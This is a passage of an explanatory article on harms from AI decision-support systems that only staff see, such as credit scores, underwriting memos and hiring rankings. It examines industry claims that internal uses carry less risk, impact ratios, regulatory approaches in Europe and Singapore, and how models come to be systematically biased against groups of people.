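# Harms from AI decision support that customers never see

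## What AI decision support is and whom it affects

AI decision support is the use of an AI system to give a person a score, a ranking, a summary or advice about a case that the person then decides. Banks use it to judge loan applications, insurers to price policies and settle claims, employers to sort job applicants, and managers to divide budgets. Usually only the organisation's own staff see the output, which makes it an internal use of AI. The loan applicant or job seeker deals with a form, a person or a letter, and may never learn that a model was involved. Many organisations treat internal uses as low risk because people outside the organisation don't see the output.

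AI decision support can use old or new technology. A credit-scoring formula that a bank fitted to its past loans is decision support, and so is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that summarises a forty-page file in one page. In both cases the output goes to a decision-maker, a member of staff who has the authority to depart from it. Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly distinguishes AI-assisted decisions, in which a person considers the output as part of a wider process, from fully automated ones, in which the output and the action that follows take effect without any human involvement or oversight.

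### Five common forms

The ICO sorts model outputs into predictions (this borrower will not default), recommendations and classifications (this email is spam). These categories describe what a model computes, but the same prediction can be presented to an employee in several ways. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making*, reviewed the research on such systems and argued that developers have put a disproportionate share of their effort into the technology itself. How a person receives the information, including the order it comes in, also matters. Five forms of presentation are common.

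The simplest form of AI decision support is a score with a cut-off. The model gives each case a number, often an estimated probability, and the organisation picks the value at which the treatment changes. Suppose a lender quickly approves applicants with an estimated default risk under 6% and gives the rest a full review. Applicants at 5.9% and 6.1% are then treated differently, though their estimated risks are almost the same. The lender chooses the cut-off based on how much risk it wants to carry, and an employee who sees only "above" or "below" does not learn how close the case was.

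A ranked list puts cases in order but doesn't show whether any of them is suitable. The tenth candidate in a strong pool may be better than the first in a weak one. Recruiters read from the top and stop when they have enough names or run out of time, which excludes everyone further down even though nobody chose a cut-off.

When an AI system produces a shortlist, it has already excluded the other cases, and staff don't see those unless they look for them.

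To produce a written summary, a language model reads the claim file, the interview notes or the customer's history and writes a few paragraphs. The summary may contain no number or recommendation, but it still affects the decision through which facts it includes, leaves out and puts first.

Open-ended advice from a chatbot is the least structured form of AI decision support. A manager describes a situation in her own words and asks what to do, and the answer depends on how she phrases the question. Such questions have no fixed target (the quantity a model is built to predict, such as default within two years), so nobody can look up how often the tool answers them correctly. The exchange may also leave no record unless the organisation keeps logs.

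Products often combine these. A single recruitment package can score applicants, rank them, cut the list to twenty and write a paragraph on each.

### Who sees, who decides, who bears the outcome

The labels "internal" and "customer-facing" describe who sees an AI system's output, but don't identify who makes the decision or who is affected by the result. The labels therefore can't settle how much harm a system could do, although people use them as if they did.

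The user is whoever sees the AI system's output. The decision-maker receives that output, directly or through a colleague, and makes or signs the decision. The affected person bears the outcome. In a small firm the user and the decision-maker are usually the same person, while in a bank an analyst may read a score and write it up for a manager who signs. The affected person need not be a customer, and may instead be a job applicant or a warehouse worker whose hours a manager cuts after reading a forecast.

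Some arrangements don't fit neatly into these distinctions. For example, a call-centre agent might type a customer's question into a chatbot and read the answer out over the phone. Formally this is internal use, since only the agent sees the screen. But if the chatbot answers that a policy excludes flood damage, the customer hears that answer unchanged and may decide not to claim, without anyone at the insurer having made a decision. The agent both uses the chatbot and relays its output, so the customer acts on that output almost as directly as if she had typed the question herself. The agent can protect her from a wrong answer only if he knows the policy well enough to notice it and has time to check.

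A credit score that a lender buys from another firm raises a different difficulty, because the vendor (the firm that supplies the system) computes the score but the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the lender) acts on it. The lender's staff refuse the loans, often without knowing how the vendor arrived at the score. The score is also not strictly internal, since in many countries people can look up their own, though perhaps in a different version from the one the lender bought. Applicants still cannot see what the lender saw or how the lender interpreted it.

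When staff accept every recommendation a system makes, the system may be the real decision-maker and their signature a formality, but they might also have reached the same decisions unaided. Telling these apart requires measuring influence, which is how much a recommendation changes the chance of a given decision when the case is otherwise the same. Suppose two similar groups of underwriters (the employees who judge whether to lend) review the same hundred loan files, with every file marked "refuse" for one group and "approve" for the other. If the first group refuses 95 and the second refuses 20, the recommendation changed 75 decisions. If they refuse 95 and 93, it changed almost none, and the underwriters were deciding for themselves. Strong influence can reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or well-founded trust in a good model, and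 an acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these either.

### One loan, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bakery owner asks her bank for a loan to buy a second oven and hire another baker.

| Step | What happens | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Application | She fills in a form and uploads two years of accounts. | All of it |
| Data gathering | The bank adds a credit score from an outside vendor and the history of her business account. | A line in the terms about credit checks |
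| Model score | The bank's model puts her risk of default within two years at 9%. The cut-off for quick approval is 6%, so the file goes to an underwriter. | "Your application is under review" |
| Memo | A language model drafts a credit memo from the file. The underwriter corrects one figure, adds a sentence and recommends refusal. | Nothing |
| Decision | A credit manager reads the memo and signs. | Nothing |
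| Letter | The bank writes to refuse the loan, giving "insufficient cash flow" as the reason. | The letter |

Three people at the bank could influence the outcome: the underwriter, the credit manager and whoever set the cut-off. The underwriter is the user of both the score and the draft memo. The credit manager is the decision-maker but sees the model's output second-hand, by which time 9% may have become "elevated risk" in the memo's second paragraph. The outcome affects the owner and also the baker she would have hired, who was never the bank's customer and will not hear about any of this.

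Suppose roadworks closed the owner's street for three months last year. Her takings fell, then recovered. The accounts make the business look as if it is in decline, and both the score and the memo are based on the accounts. The owner could easily explain the drop, but she does not know that anyone needs an explanation. The reason in the letter is accurate but incomplete, and it gives her no way to find the problem. The procedure allows the underwriter to ring her and ask, and a good underwriter might. If he does not, the one person who knows about the roadworks sees only the beginning and end of the process.

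Staff may not see much more than customers do. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that "no one—including the employer—can adequately explain". The EEOC enforces the law against discrimination at work.

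### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The bakery owner also cannot tell whether the bank refuses people like her more often than others, because no single file could show that. Finding out requires counting the bank's decisions for each group. The usual way to compare those counts is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group.

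Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a ranking tool puts 60 of the men and 21 of the women on the shortlist. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example falls below that threshold, but three more women on the shortlist would bring the ratio to exactly 0.80. Because the ratio varies a good deal when numbers are small, it is best read as a reason to look further. It also doesn't show whether the tool measures anything the job requires, which Burrows regards as the central question in civil rights law for any screening device.

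The impact ratio depends on which step of the selection process is measured. Suppose the interviewers go on to hire 12 of the 60 shortlisted men and 6 of the 21 shortlisted women. That is 6% of all the men who applied and 6% of all the women, for an impact ratio of 1.0. Under the same guidelines, agencies look first at the selection process as a whole. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, they ask an employer to evaluate a single component, such as a decision support tool, only in unusual circumstances. In this example the interviewers happened to offset the tool's effect, so anyone who counted only the hires would miss it.

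The guidelines are now in dispute. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. It objected to disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be held liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed its references to them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rescission of its own guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, with no change to how other agencies apply them. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers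 can still face disparate-impact claims. The dispute does not affect the ratio as arithmetic, which works for loans and insurance as well as for jobs, although the rule covers only employment.

### How common internal uses are

The best recent figures on AI use come from finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, including 203 fintechs (technology-led newcomers) and 149 traditional institutions. The most common uses were mostly internal: process automation (79% of firms), data visualisation (75%) and software development (75%). Few of these directly affect any one person's loan or job. The uses that do are less common, and many are still trials.

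| Use | Fully deployed | Pilot or in development | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% | 54% |
| Human resources and workforce management | 11% | 34% | 45% |
| Claims management | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Insurance risk and underwriting | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The two insurance rows probably understate use among insurers, because the percentages are shares of all responding firms, most of which do not sell insurance. The use of AI in human resources seems likely to grow. Among firms that were already scaling up AI or transforming themselves around it, 71% used it in human resources, compared with 36% of the rest. This was the widest such gap for any use in the survey.

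These numbers come from voluntary, self-reported answers, and the researchers suspect that firms keen on AI were more likely to respond. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, so the sample provides little information about the few very large banks that make many of the world's lending decisions. The survey counts each use once per firm, whether it affects ten loans or ten million. It does not separate firms whose models approve loans without human review from firms whose models advise underwriters, so the 54% cannot be taken as the share of lenders using decision support as defined here. The survey may also undercount AI use, because senior staff filled in the questionnaire and may not know about employees who paste customer files into chatbots.

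The Cambridge researchers group uses of AI in finance by where the work sits inside the firm, so underwriting falls under "risk and compliance" and human resources under "operations", alongside tasks whose mistakes mostly harm the firm itself. They describe AI as concentrated in functions where "the risk of error is bounded", which seems fair for software development or charts of sales data but less so for underwriting or hiring. About two-thirds of the firms surveyed do not monitor their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination, and presumably few of those have calculated an impact ratio for a model that their underwriters or recruiters use.

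## The argument that internal uses carry less risk

Insurers, banks and their regulators often distinguish AI that customers use from AI that only staff see. They draw the line in different places, and few explain why the distinction should matter.

### Where the industry draws the line

Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, asked for "different requirements" for customer-facing and internal uses of AI in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). It was commenting on draft guidance from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance and pensions authority. The federation made the request twice in six pages and gave no reason for it. The rest of the response suggests that it wanted the lighter requirements for internal uses, though it did not say so outright. It argued that new obligations would add nothing to consumer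 protection and could severely hamper innovation.

EIOPA's final *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (August 2025) advises insurers to first assess how much each AI system could affect customers and the company, then choose proportionate controls. It covers systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include systems used in motor and home insurance, for example, but not those used for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health insurance.

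Paragraph 3.3 of the Opinion lists things for insurers to weigh, including the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data and how far the system can act on its own. The list also includes whether customers use the system or whether it serves purely internal purposes "that do not involve decision-making with a direct customer impact". A tool that helps employees search the company's travel policy meets that condition, but on the natural reading, a score that an underwriter reads before turning down a driver does not, because the refusal affects the driver directly even though she never sees the score. An insurer could try to argue that the score itself decides nothing, and the wording is loose enough to allow the attempt, especially for a tool two steps removed from the decision, such as one that summarises claim files for an analyst who briefs a manager.

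American banks describe their own practice in similar terms. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), which summarises research by the American Bankers Association, reports that banks are prioritising "low-risk applications that support human judgment" over customer-facing uses and autonomous decisions. The examples are policy analysis, compliance testing, document review, research and internal communications. None of these approves or refuses anybody, so "low-risk" may well describe most of them fairly. But an underwriting score also supports human judgment, and "document review" could mean reading either a supplier's contract or a loan applicant's accounts.

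The most careful statement from industry came from ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia. In a reply to Singapore's financial regulator, it wanted "low-risk and/or internal AI" to be treated differently from AI that clients use or that has a high impact. The "and/or" is ambiguous, because an underwriting score would get lighter treatment if being internal were enough, but not if the tool also had to be low-risk. Later in the document, ASIFMA said that whether a tool is internal "should inform the risk assessment but not automatically determine it". It also wanted AI that influences decisions about clients to remain clearly covered by the rules. This position is close to EIOPA's and differs from the common assumption that a system is safe because customers never see it.

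### The argument, step by step

None of these organisations sets out a full argument for treating internal uses as less risky. The case that their requests seem to rely on has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers are exposed only to the AI systems they meet.
2. When staff receive the output instead, they catch its errors.
3. The errors that staff miss are cheap and reversible, because they happen inside the organisation.
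4. Lighter controls are therefore enough for internal uses.

All of this is true of some internal tools. The trouble comes when an organisation applies it to all of them.

### Are customers exposed only to what they meet?

Chatbots provide the best support for this premise because their mistakes reach customers directly. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It answered that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. No employee had read the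 chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it, and an agent who knew the policy would probably have corrected it.

A public chatbot is also open to anyone, including people trying to make it misbehave, while the users of an internal tool are employees, whom the organisation can teach about the tool's weaknesses. These are good reasons for strict controls on customer-facing systems.

These arguments do not show that people are safe from systems they never see, because the outcome affects them no matter who reads the output. The bakery owner in the earlier example never saw her 9% default score or the memo that a language model drafted about her, but the bank used both to refuse her loan.

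Seeing the output can protect people. Moffatt could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy page, and he sent a screenshot with his complaint. An Air Canada representative then conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading. The bakery owner has no such evidence because the system's output is hidden from customers. EIOPA expects insurers to offer a complaints procedure to customers harmed by an AI system. A customer who doesn't know about the system can still complain that the decision was wrong, but she can't point to the number or sentence that made it wrong.

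Insurance Europe came close to conceding that AI systems customers never see can discriminate against them. One of the criteria in EIOPA's draft was a system's potential to harm the right to non-discrimination. The federation objected that any AI system "with direct or indirect impact on customers" could do that, so insurers would have to class all such systems as high-risk. It meant this as a criticism of the criterion, which EIOPA kept, but systems with an indirect impact include ones that customers never see.

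### Do staff catch the errors?

A competent underwriter has the whole file, years of experience and the authority to disagree with a model. She can also telephone the applicant, which the model cannot do. Even an imperfect check helps a lot if it is independent of the model. If a model misjudges 300 of 10,000 applicants and reviewers catch four-fifths of those mistakes, only 60 people get the wrong decision. A customer who uses a chatbot has no such protection unless she checks the answer herself.

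The calculation assumes that reviewers have a real chance of noticing each mistake. They will often notice a turnover figure with an extra zero, but they are much less likely to notice a default risk of 9% that should have been 5%, since both numbers look plausible. In the bakery case, the model and the underwriter both relied on accounts that didn't mention the roadworks, so rereading the file would not have helped. In experiments, how often people catch errors varies with the task and with how the system presents its advice.

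Some of the industry's requests would also remove the check this premise depends on. Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to accept system-level oversight as sufficient. It distinguished a "human in the loop", who takes part in every run of a process, from a "human on the loop", who supervises the system as a whole. For low-risk applications, it wanted automated oversight, with people stepping in only for material decisions or anomalies.

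Having staff review only anomalies is reasonable for sorting post. It may also be reasonable for paying small claims quickly, since a customer who receives too little can object. But an insurer that does this can't also justify light controls by saying that staff check each case. Staff will also miss errors that look ordinary, such as the plausible 9%. If the insurer counts every refusal as a "material decision", a person will review those cases, and the quality of that review then needs testing.

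### Are internal errors cheap and reversible?

Internal uses do carry less risk in much office work. If a search tool gives an employee the wrong version of the expenses policy, a colleague corrects her and the company loses ten minutes. She can rewrite a bad draft before anyone outside sees it. Software developers can usually restore an earlier version of a program. Most of the uses that the American banks listed are of this kind, which is probably why the premise seems obvious to people who use AI mainly for such tasks.

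A decision about a person stops being internal when the organisation acts on it. If an employer finds an error in its ranking after filling the job, that doesn't create another job for the applicant who was wrongly ranked. By the time the bank finds its error, the bakery owner may have signed a more expensive loan elsewhere or given up on the oven. The bank could reverse its refusal the next day, but someone would first have to know it was wrong, and a refused borrower never gets the chance to show she would have repaid.

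The cost of an error also depends on whose losses are counted. A wrong refusal costs the bank the profit on one loan, a small sum that appears in no report. The owner who was refused bears most of the loss. An organisation that ranks its AI systems by the damage they could do to its own accounts will put this one near the bottom. EIOPA asks insurers to consider effects on customers as well as effects on the insurer's finances, legal obligations, reputation and ability to keep operating.

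Some back-office tasks affect people indirectly. One is compliance testing, which is on the American bankers' list of low-risk uses. Suppose a bank uses a language model to check whether its letters to borrowers in arrears follow the rules, and the model passes a template that leaves out borrowers' right to ask for more time. That one mistake is in a document no customer will read, but it leaves every borrower who gets the letter worse off.

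### Are lighter controls enough?

Controls on one system take up staff time that is needed to test others. A bank that puts its IT helpdesk bot through the same checks as its credit model will either neglect the credit model or stop buying useful software. ASIFMA warned that keeping a complete record of every AI use would be an "immense operational burden" and could discourage firms from adopting AI. Regulators accept that lower-risk uses need fewer checks. EIOPA allows a simple assessment where an insurer can expect only minimal impact, and says its expectations for such systems would be "very limited".

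The difficulty is deciding which systems qualify. ASIFMA suggested that firms should not have to document how they selected low-risk AI, that they should record only a few facts about each low-risk use, and that such uses may not need the full set of evaluations. Under these proposals, if the bank in the bakery example filed its memo-writing tool under "internal productivity", it would collect little of the evidence that could reveal the misclassification, so the error could last for years.

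Uses also change after an organisation has labelled them. An insurer might approve a language model for summarising meetings, find that it works well, and let claims handlers try it on medical reports. The software and its users are the same, so nobody thinks to assess it again. In EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were already using generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The labels insurers choose for these trials may stay with the tools after they enter regular use.

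### Comparing a chatbot with an underwriting score

A rough way to compare two systems is to multiply four numbers for each: the number of people it deals with in a year, its error rate, the share of errors that affect an outcome, and the average loss to a person when one does. The figures below, which are invented, compare a chatbot that answers customers' questions on a bank's website with a score that the bank's underwriters see when they consider a loan.

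| | Website chatbot | Underwriting score |
|---|---|---|
| People per year | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 3% |
| Errors | 2,000 | 300 |
| Share that reach an outcome | 30% | 80% |
| People harmed | 600 | 240 |
| Average loss | £40 | £2,000 |
| Total loss per year | £24,000 | £480,000 |

Most of the chatbot's errors do no damage, because customers check the answer or don't act on it. The underwriters correct only a fifth of the score's errors. The chatbot still harms more people, but the score does 20 times as much damage, because losing a loan costs far more than following a bad answer about, say, an overdraft fee.

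The two systems would do equal harm if a wrong refusal cost only £100, as it might where applicants can easily get the same loan elsewhere. They would also do equal harm if underwriters caught 96% of the score's errors instead of 20%, so the bank would need that level of checking to treat the two systems alike. Chatbot errors can also cost more than £40. Moffatt's damages were worth about £380 at the time. If each of the 600 misled customers lost that much, the chatbot's total would be £228,000, still less than half of the score's.

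Of the four numbers, only the share of errors that reach an outcome depends directly on whether an employee stands between the system and the customer. Knowing only that a system is internal therefore gives very little information about the other three.

### What the formula omits

The formula doesn't account for how long an error lasts. A bank may hear of a chatbot fault within weeks because customers complain, but refused applicants don't know that there is a score to complain about. If the bank corrects the chatbot after one month and the score after three years, the chatbot's total harm is £2,000 and the score's is £1.44 million, 720 times as much.

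An average also does not show who bears the loss. The score's £480,000 could be 240 people losing £2,000 each, or 239 people losing nothing and one losing her business. All 240 could live in the same district or belong to the same ethnic group. The total would be the same in each case, but most people would not consider these outcomes equally bad, and the law might treat them differently too.

The formula counts gross harm, so it ignores the mistakes underwriters made before they had a model. If they would wrongly refuse 4% of applicants when working alone, the same calculation gives a loss of £800,000 a year, which means the score saves people £320,000 a year. In that case, a bank that withdrew the score because of the table would increase the losses. The chatbot should also be compared with what it replaced, which may have been a telephone line that gave wrong answers too, or one that customers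 couldn't get through to. These comparisons require records from before the system was introduced, which organisations don't always keep.

Other effects are hard to quantify, such as the harm to the baker whom the owner would have hired, who is not among the 10,000 applicants. Some errors are loans that the bank should have refused, where the borrower can't repay and ends up worse off than if it had refused her. The error rate and the share of errors that affect an outcome are usually guesses, because measuring them requires finding out which decisions were wrong.

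### Singapore's alternative: impact, complexity and reliance

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed a different way to sort AI systems. Its draft guidelines asked financial institutions to grade each use on at least three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Who sees the output is not a separate dimension. *From principles to practice*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, defines impact as the consequences of a failure for the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, what the institution applies it to and the data it uses. Reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how much humans oversee the process it supports.

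ASIFMA supported impact and reliance but reported that most of its members opposed complexity as a main dimension. It argued that complexity doesn't reliably track real-world harm, since a simple model can be high-risk if it affects clients and a complicated staff tool can be low-risk. Suppose a bank rates the invented systems above from 1 to 3 on each dimension and adds up the ratings. The chatbot might get 1 for impact, 3 for complexity and 3 for reliance, a total of 7. The underwriting score, a short formula that a person reviews, might get 3, 1 and 2, a total of 6. The bank would then put stricter controls on the chatbot, which does a twentieth as much harm as the underwriting score. Without complexity, the chatbot would total 4 and the underwriting score 5, so the underwriting score would get the stricter controls.

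There is still a case for keeping complexity as a factor in grading risk. According to the law firm's summary in Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, MAS was worried that the risks of newer and more complex technologies are less well understood. A bank can read a ten-line formula and see what it will do with a missing value, but it can't do that with a language model. Complexity is therefore a useful measure of how uncertain the bank should be about its other estimates. ASIFMA's own suggestion to treat complexity as a secondary factor that adjusts a grade seems about right.

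Very simple tools may escape the grading. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note, explains that under the draft, tools that only follow rules written in advance did not count as AI. But such rules can refuse someone a loan, just as a model can. EIOPA avoids part of this gap by noting that existing insurance law already requires proportionate governance of mathematical models, whether or not they are AI.

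Reliance is the dimension most closely related to the premise that staff catch errors, and it is easy to rate too low. A bank could rate reliance on the score at 1, citing the underwriter's signature as proof of oversight. If the bank measured how much the score influences underwriters, it might find that they usually follow it and raise the rating to 3.

As a further safeguard, Baker McKenzie notes, the draft had institutions assess each use twice, before and after applying their controls. If the underwriters' review counts as a control, the two assessments of the invented score would show losses of £600,000 a year without the review and £480,000 with it. The review would then prevent £120,000 of losses a year, and anyone who claims that it makes the system low-risk would have to defend a specific number.

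Some commentary on the draft still used the customer-facing label. Bird & Bird expected stricter standards for AI in "customer-facing or regulated activities", with credit decisions and underwriting as examples. Customers don't see an underwriter's screen, so these examples fit only because lending and insurance are regulated, or because "customer-facing" is being used to mean anything that affects customers. If staff at one bank use the broad meaning and staff at another use the narrow one, they will classify the same score in opposite ways.

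MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Respondents to the consultation had expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations, which include assessing AI risks and applying the guidelines in proportion to them. The list does not mention impact, complexity or reliance, so the definitions above are best read as those of the draft.

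MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, and ASIFMA suggested phasing in the more complex parts. The final version takes effect in phases, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management*. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028. Institutions therefore have a year to find out whether they have put a system in the wrong category before the controls that depend on that category are due.

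## How internal models come to be wrong about people

The hypothetical underwriting score in the comparison with a chatbot was wrong about 3% of applicants. A model treats similar cases alike, so its errors tend to affect similar people, unlike typing mistakes, which can affect anyone. If it misjudges a baker whose takings dipped during roadworks, it will probably misjudge the other shopkeepers on her street too. An underwriter who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

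Researchers and regulators have described four causes of such systematic errors. A model may predict the wrong quantity, copy people's past decisions, or rely on variables that stand in for race, sex or age. Language models can also favour certain kinds of writing, including their own.

### Predicting the wrong quantity

Developers usually train a model to predict something that an organisation has already recorded for thousands of past cases. The organisation often cares about something harder to record, so the developers choose a recorded measure that seems close to it. For example, an employer wants people who do the job well but has only their managers' ratings, and a hospital wants to know how ill its patients are but has better records of what their care cost.

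The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that places are limited, so a risk score is supposed to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this type and found that it predicted health-care costs rather than illness.

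Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees several specialists and costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A programme that selects patients with predicted costs above $10,000 will miss the second patient, who needs help just as much, even if the model predicts both costs exactly.

In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients who are equally sick, because access to care is unequal. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the data covered 49,618 primary care patients, 6,079 of them Black, and cites an industry estimate that tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million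 people in the United States each year.

Changing what a model predicts can remove much of the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared prediction targets using a statistical measure of how much two groups' records differ. Among patients whom a model placed at highest risk, Black and White patients differed significantly when the model predicted total costs, but the difference disappeared when it predicted active chronic conditions. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the original finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

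Credit models are less prone to this kind of error than models in health care or hiring, because repayment is close to what a lender cares about. Lenders face a related problem, known as selective labels, because they see repayment only for the people they accepted.

### Copying past decisions

Some models learn from what staff did instead of from what happened afterwards. A lender might train a model on 50,000 old applications, each marked "approved" or "refused", so that it learns to predict the underwriter's decision. If underwriters used to refuse self-employed people who would have repaid, those refusals count as correct answers in the training data, and the more accurately the model predicts decisions, the more of those refusals it will repeat. New underwriters then see scores based on their predecessors' habits.

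The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged something close to this in a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that mainly makes and refinances private student loans. The Attorney General's Office announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains detailed allegations about both Earnest's models and its underwriters. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court tested the evidence because the agreement took the place of a lawsuit.

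Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, in which people chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default. The Attorney General's Office alleged that these choices were arbitrary and that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables predicted default or ability to repay. It also alleged that Earnest designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions.

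Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, according to the allegations, underwriters could override both approvals and prices until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording it. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

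If these allegations are right, human review made the first model's results less consistent, and the second model may then have learned some of that inconsistency. Earnest launched the new loans in 2019, after reviewers could no longer freely override the first model. It is unclear from the allegations which years' decisions the second model copied, but the example shows how a lender's software could continue a practice that its staff had stopped.

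The letters to refused applicants were allegedly wrong too. Staff picked reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. When the true reason was missing, an employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into how it had reached that decision.

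Earnest agreed to test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, which the Attorney General's Office alleged it had failed to do. It must also record each model's prediction for each applicant and how it used that prediction. With such records, a lender can start to check whether its underwriters correct the model's errors or add their own.

### Variables that stand in for race, sex or age

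A proxy is a variable that carries information about a characteristic the model is not given. The year someone left school reveals roughly how old they are. Employment gaps are more common among women, who take more parental leave. In a segregated city, a postcode can be a good guide to race. Deleting the race column from the data therefore does not stop a model from treating racial groups differently.

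Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, a US government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. A graduate of a college where 15% of borrowers default would therefore get a lower score than a graduate with the same salary and debts from a college where 3% do, because of what other people did. The Attorney General's Office alleged that the variable made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

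A proxy may also predict repayment, so removing it can make a model less accurate. A lender can measure the effect by training the model with and without the variable and comparing the error rates and impact ratios. If removing the variable barely changes accuracy and improves the ratio a lot, the lender has little reason to keep it. Earnest allegedly never ran disparate-impact tests on its variables.

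In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, Black homeowners alleged that the insurer's automated fraud-detection tools subjected their claims to more scrutiny, causing extra paperwork and delays. They argued that the tools relied on data that act as proxies for race. Their evidence included a survey of about 800 policyholders. Such a survey can show that Black homeowners waited longer, but it can't separate the software's effect from that of the staff who handled the claims. In September 2023 the judge dismissed part of the case but let a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. A judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the software was biased.

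### Mortgage applications and language models

Language models complicate the problem because nobody chose their variables. They learned from huge amounts of text, and a loan file contains names, addresses and other details that a conventional credit formula would ignore.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran the first large test of this in mortgage lending. They took 1,000 real American loan applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores and keeping everything else the same. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

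When the application described the borrower as Black, the model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average. Both gaps were larger for people with weaker credit. On an average-sized loan, the higher rate would cost a borrower with a fairly low credit score about $35,000 in extra interest over 30 years. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from three companies.

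Real lenders don't include the applicant's race in the file they use to decide, and Bowen and colleagues did not expect banks to use an unmodified chatbot for underwriting. In conference slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) reported much smaller gaps when they replaced the stated race with a cue. When the cue was a name that most people perceive as Black or White, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. When it was a city with many or few Black residents, approvals did not differ detectably, and the interest gap was 0.06 points.

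More financial information may also help. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) stated the applicant's race in both a short prompt and a longer one with more financial detail. The longer prompt generally produced smaller and less frequent gaps in interest rates, presumably because it gave the models more relevant facts.

In *Hidden in the Reasons* (November 2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues used the neighbourhood as the cue. They started with real applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They then made a second version of each, replacing only the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents with the figures for a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. They submitted the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models.

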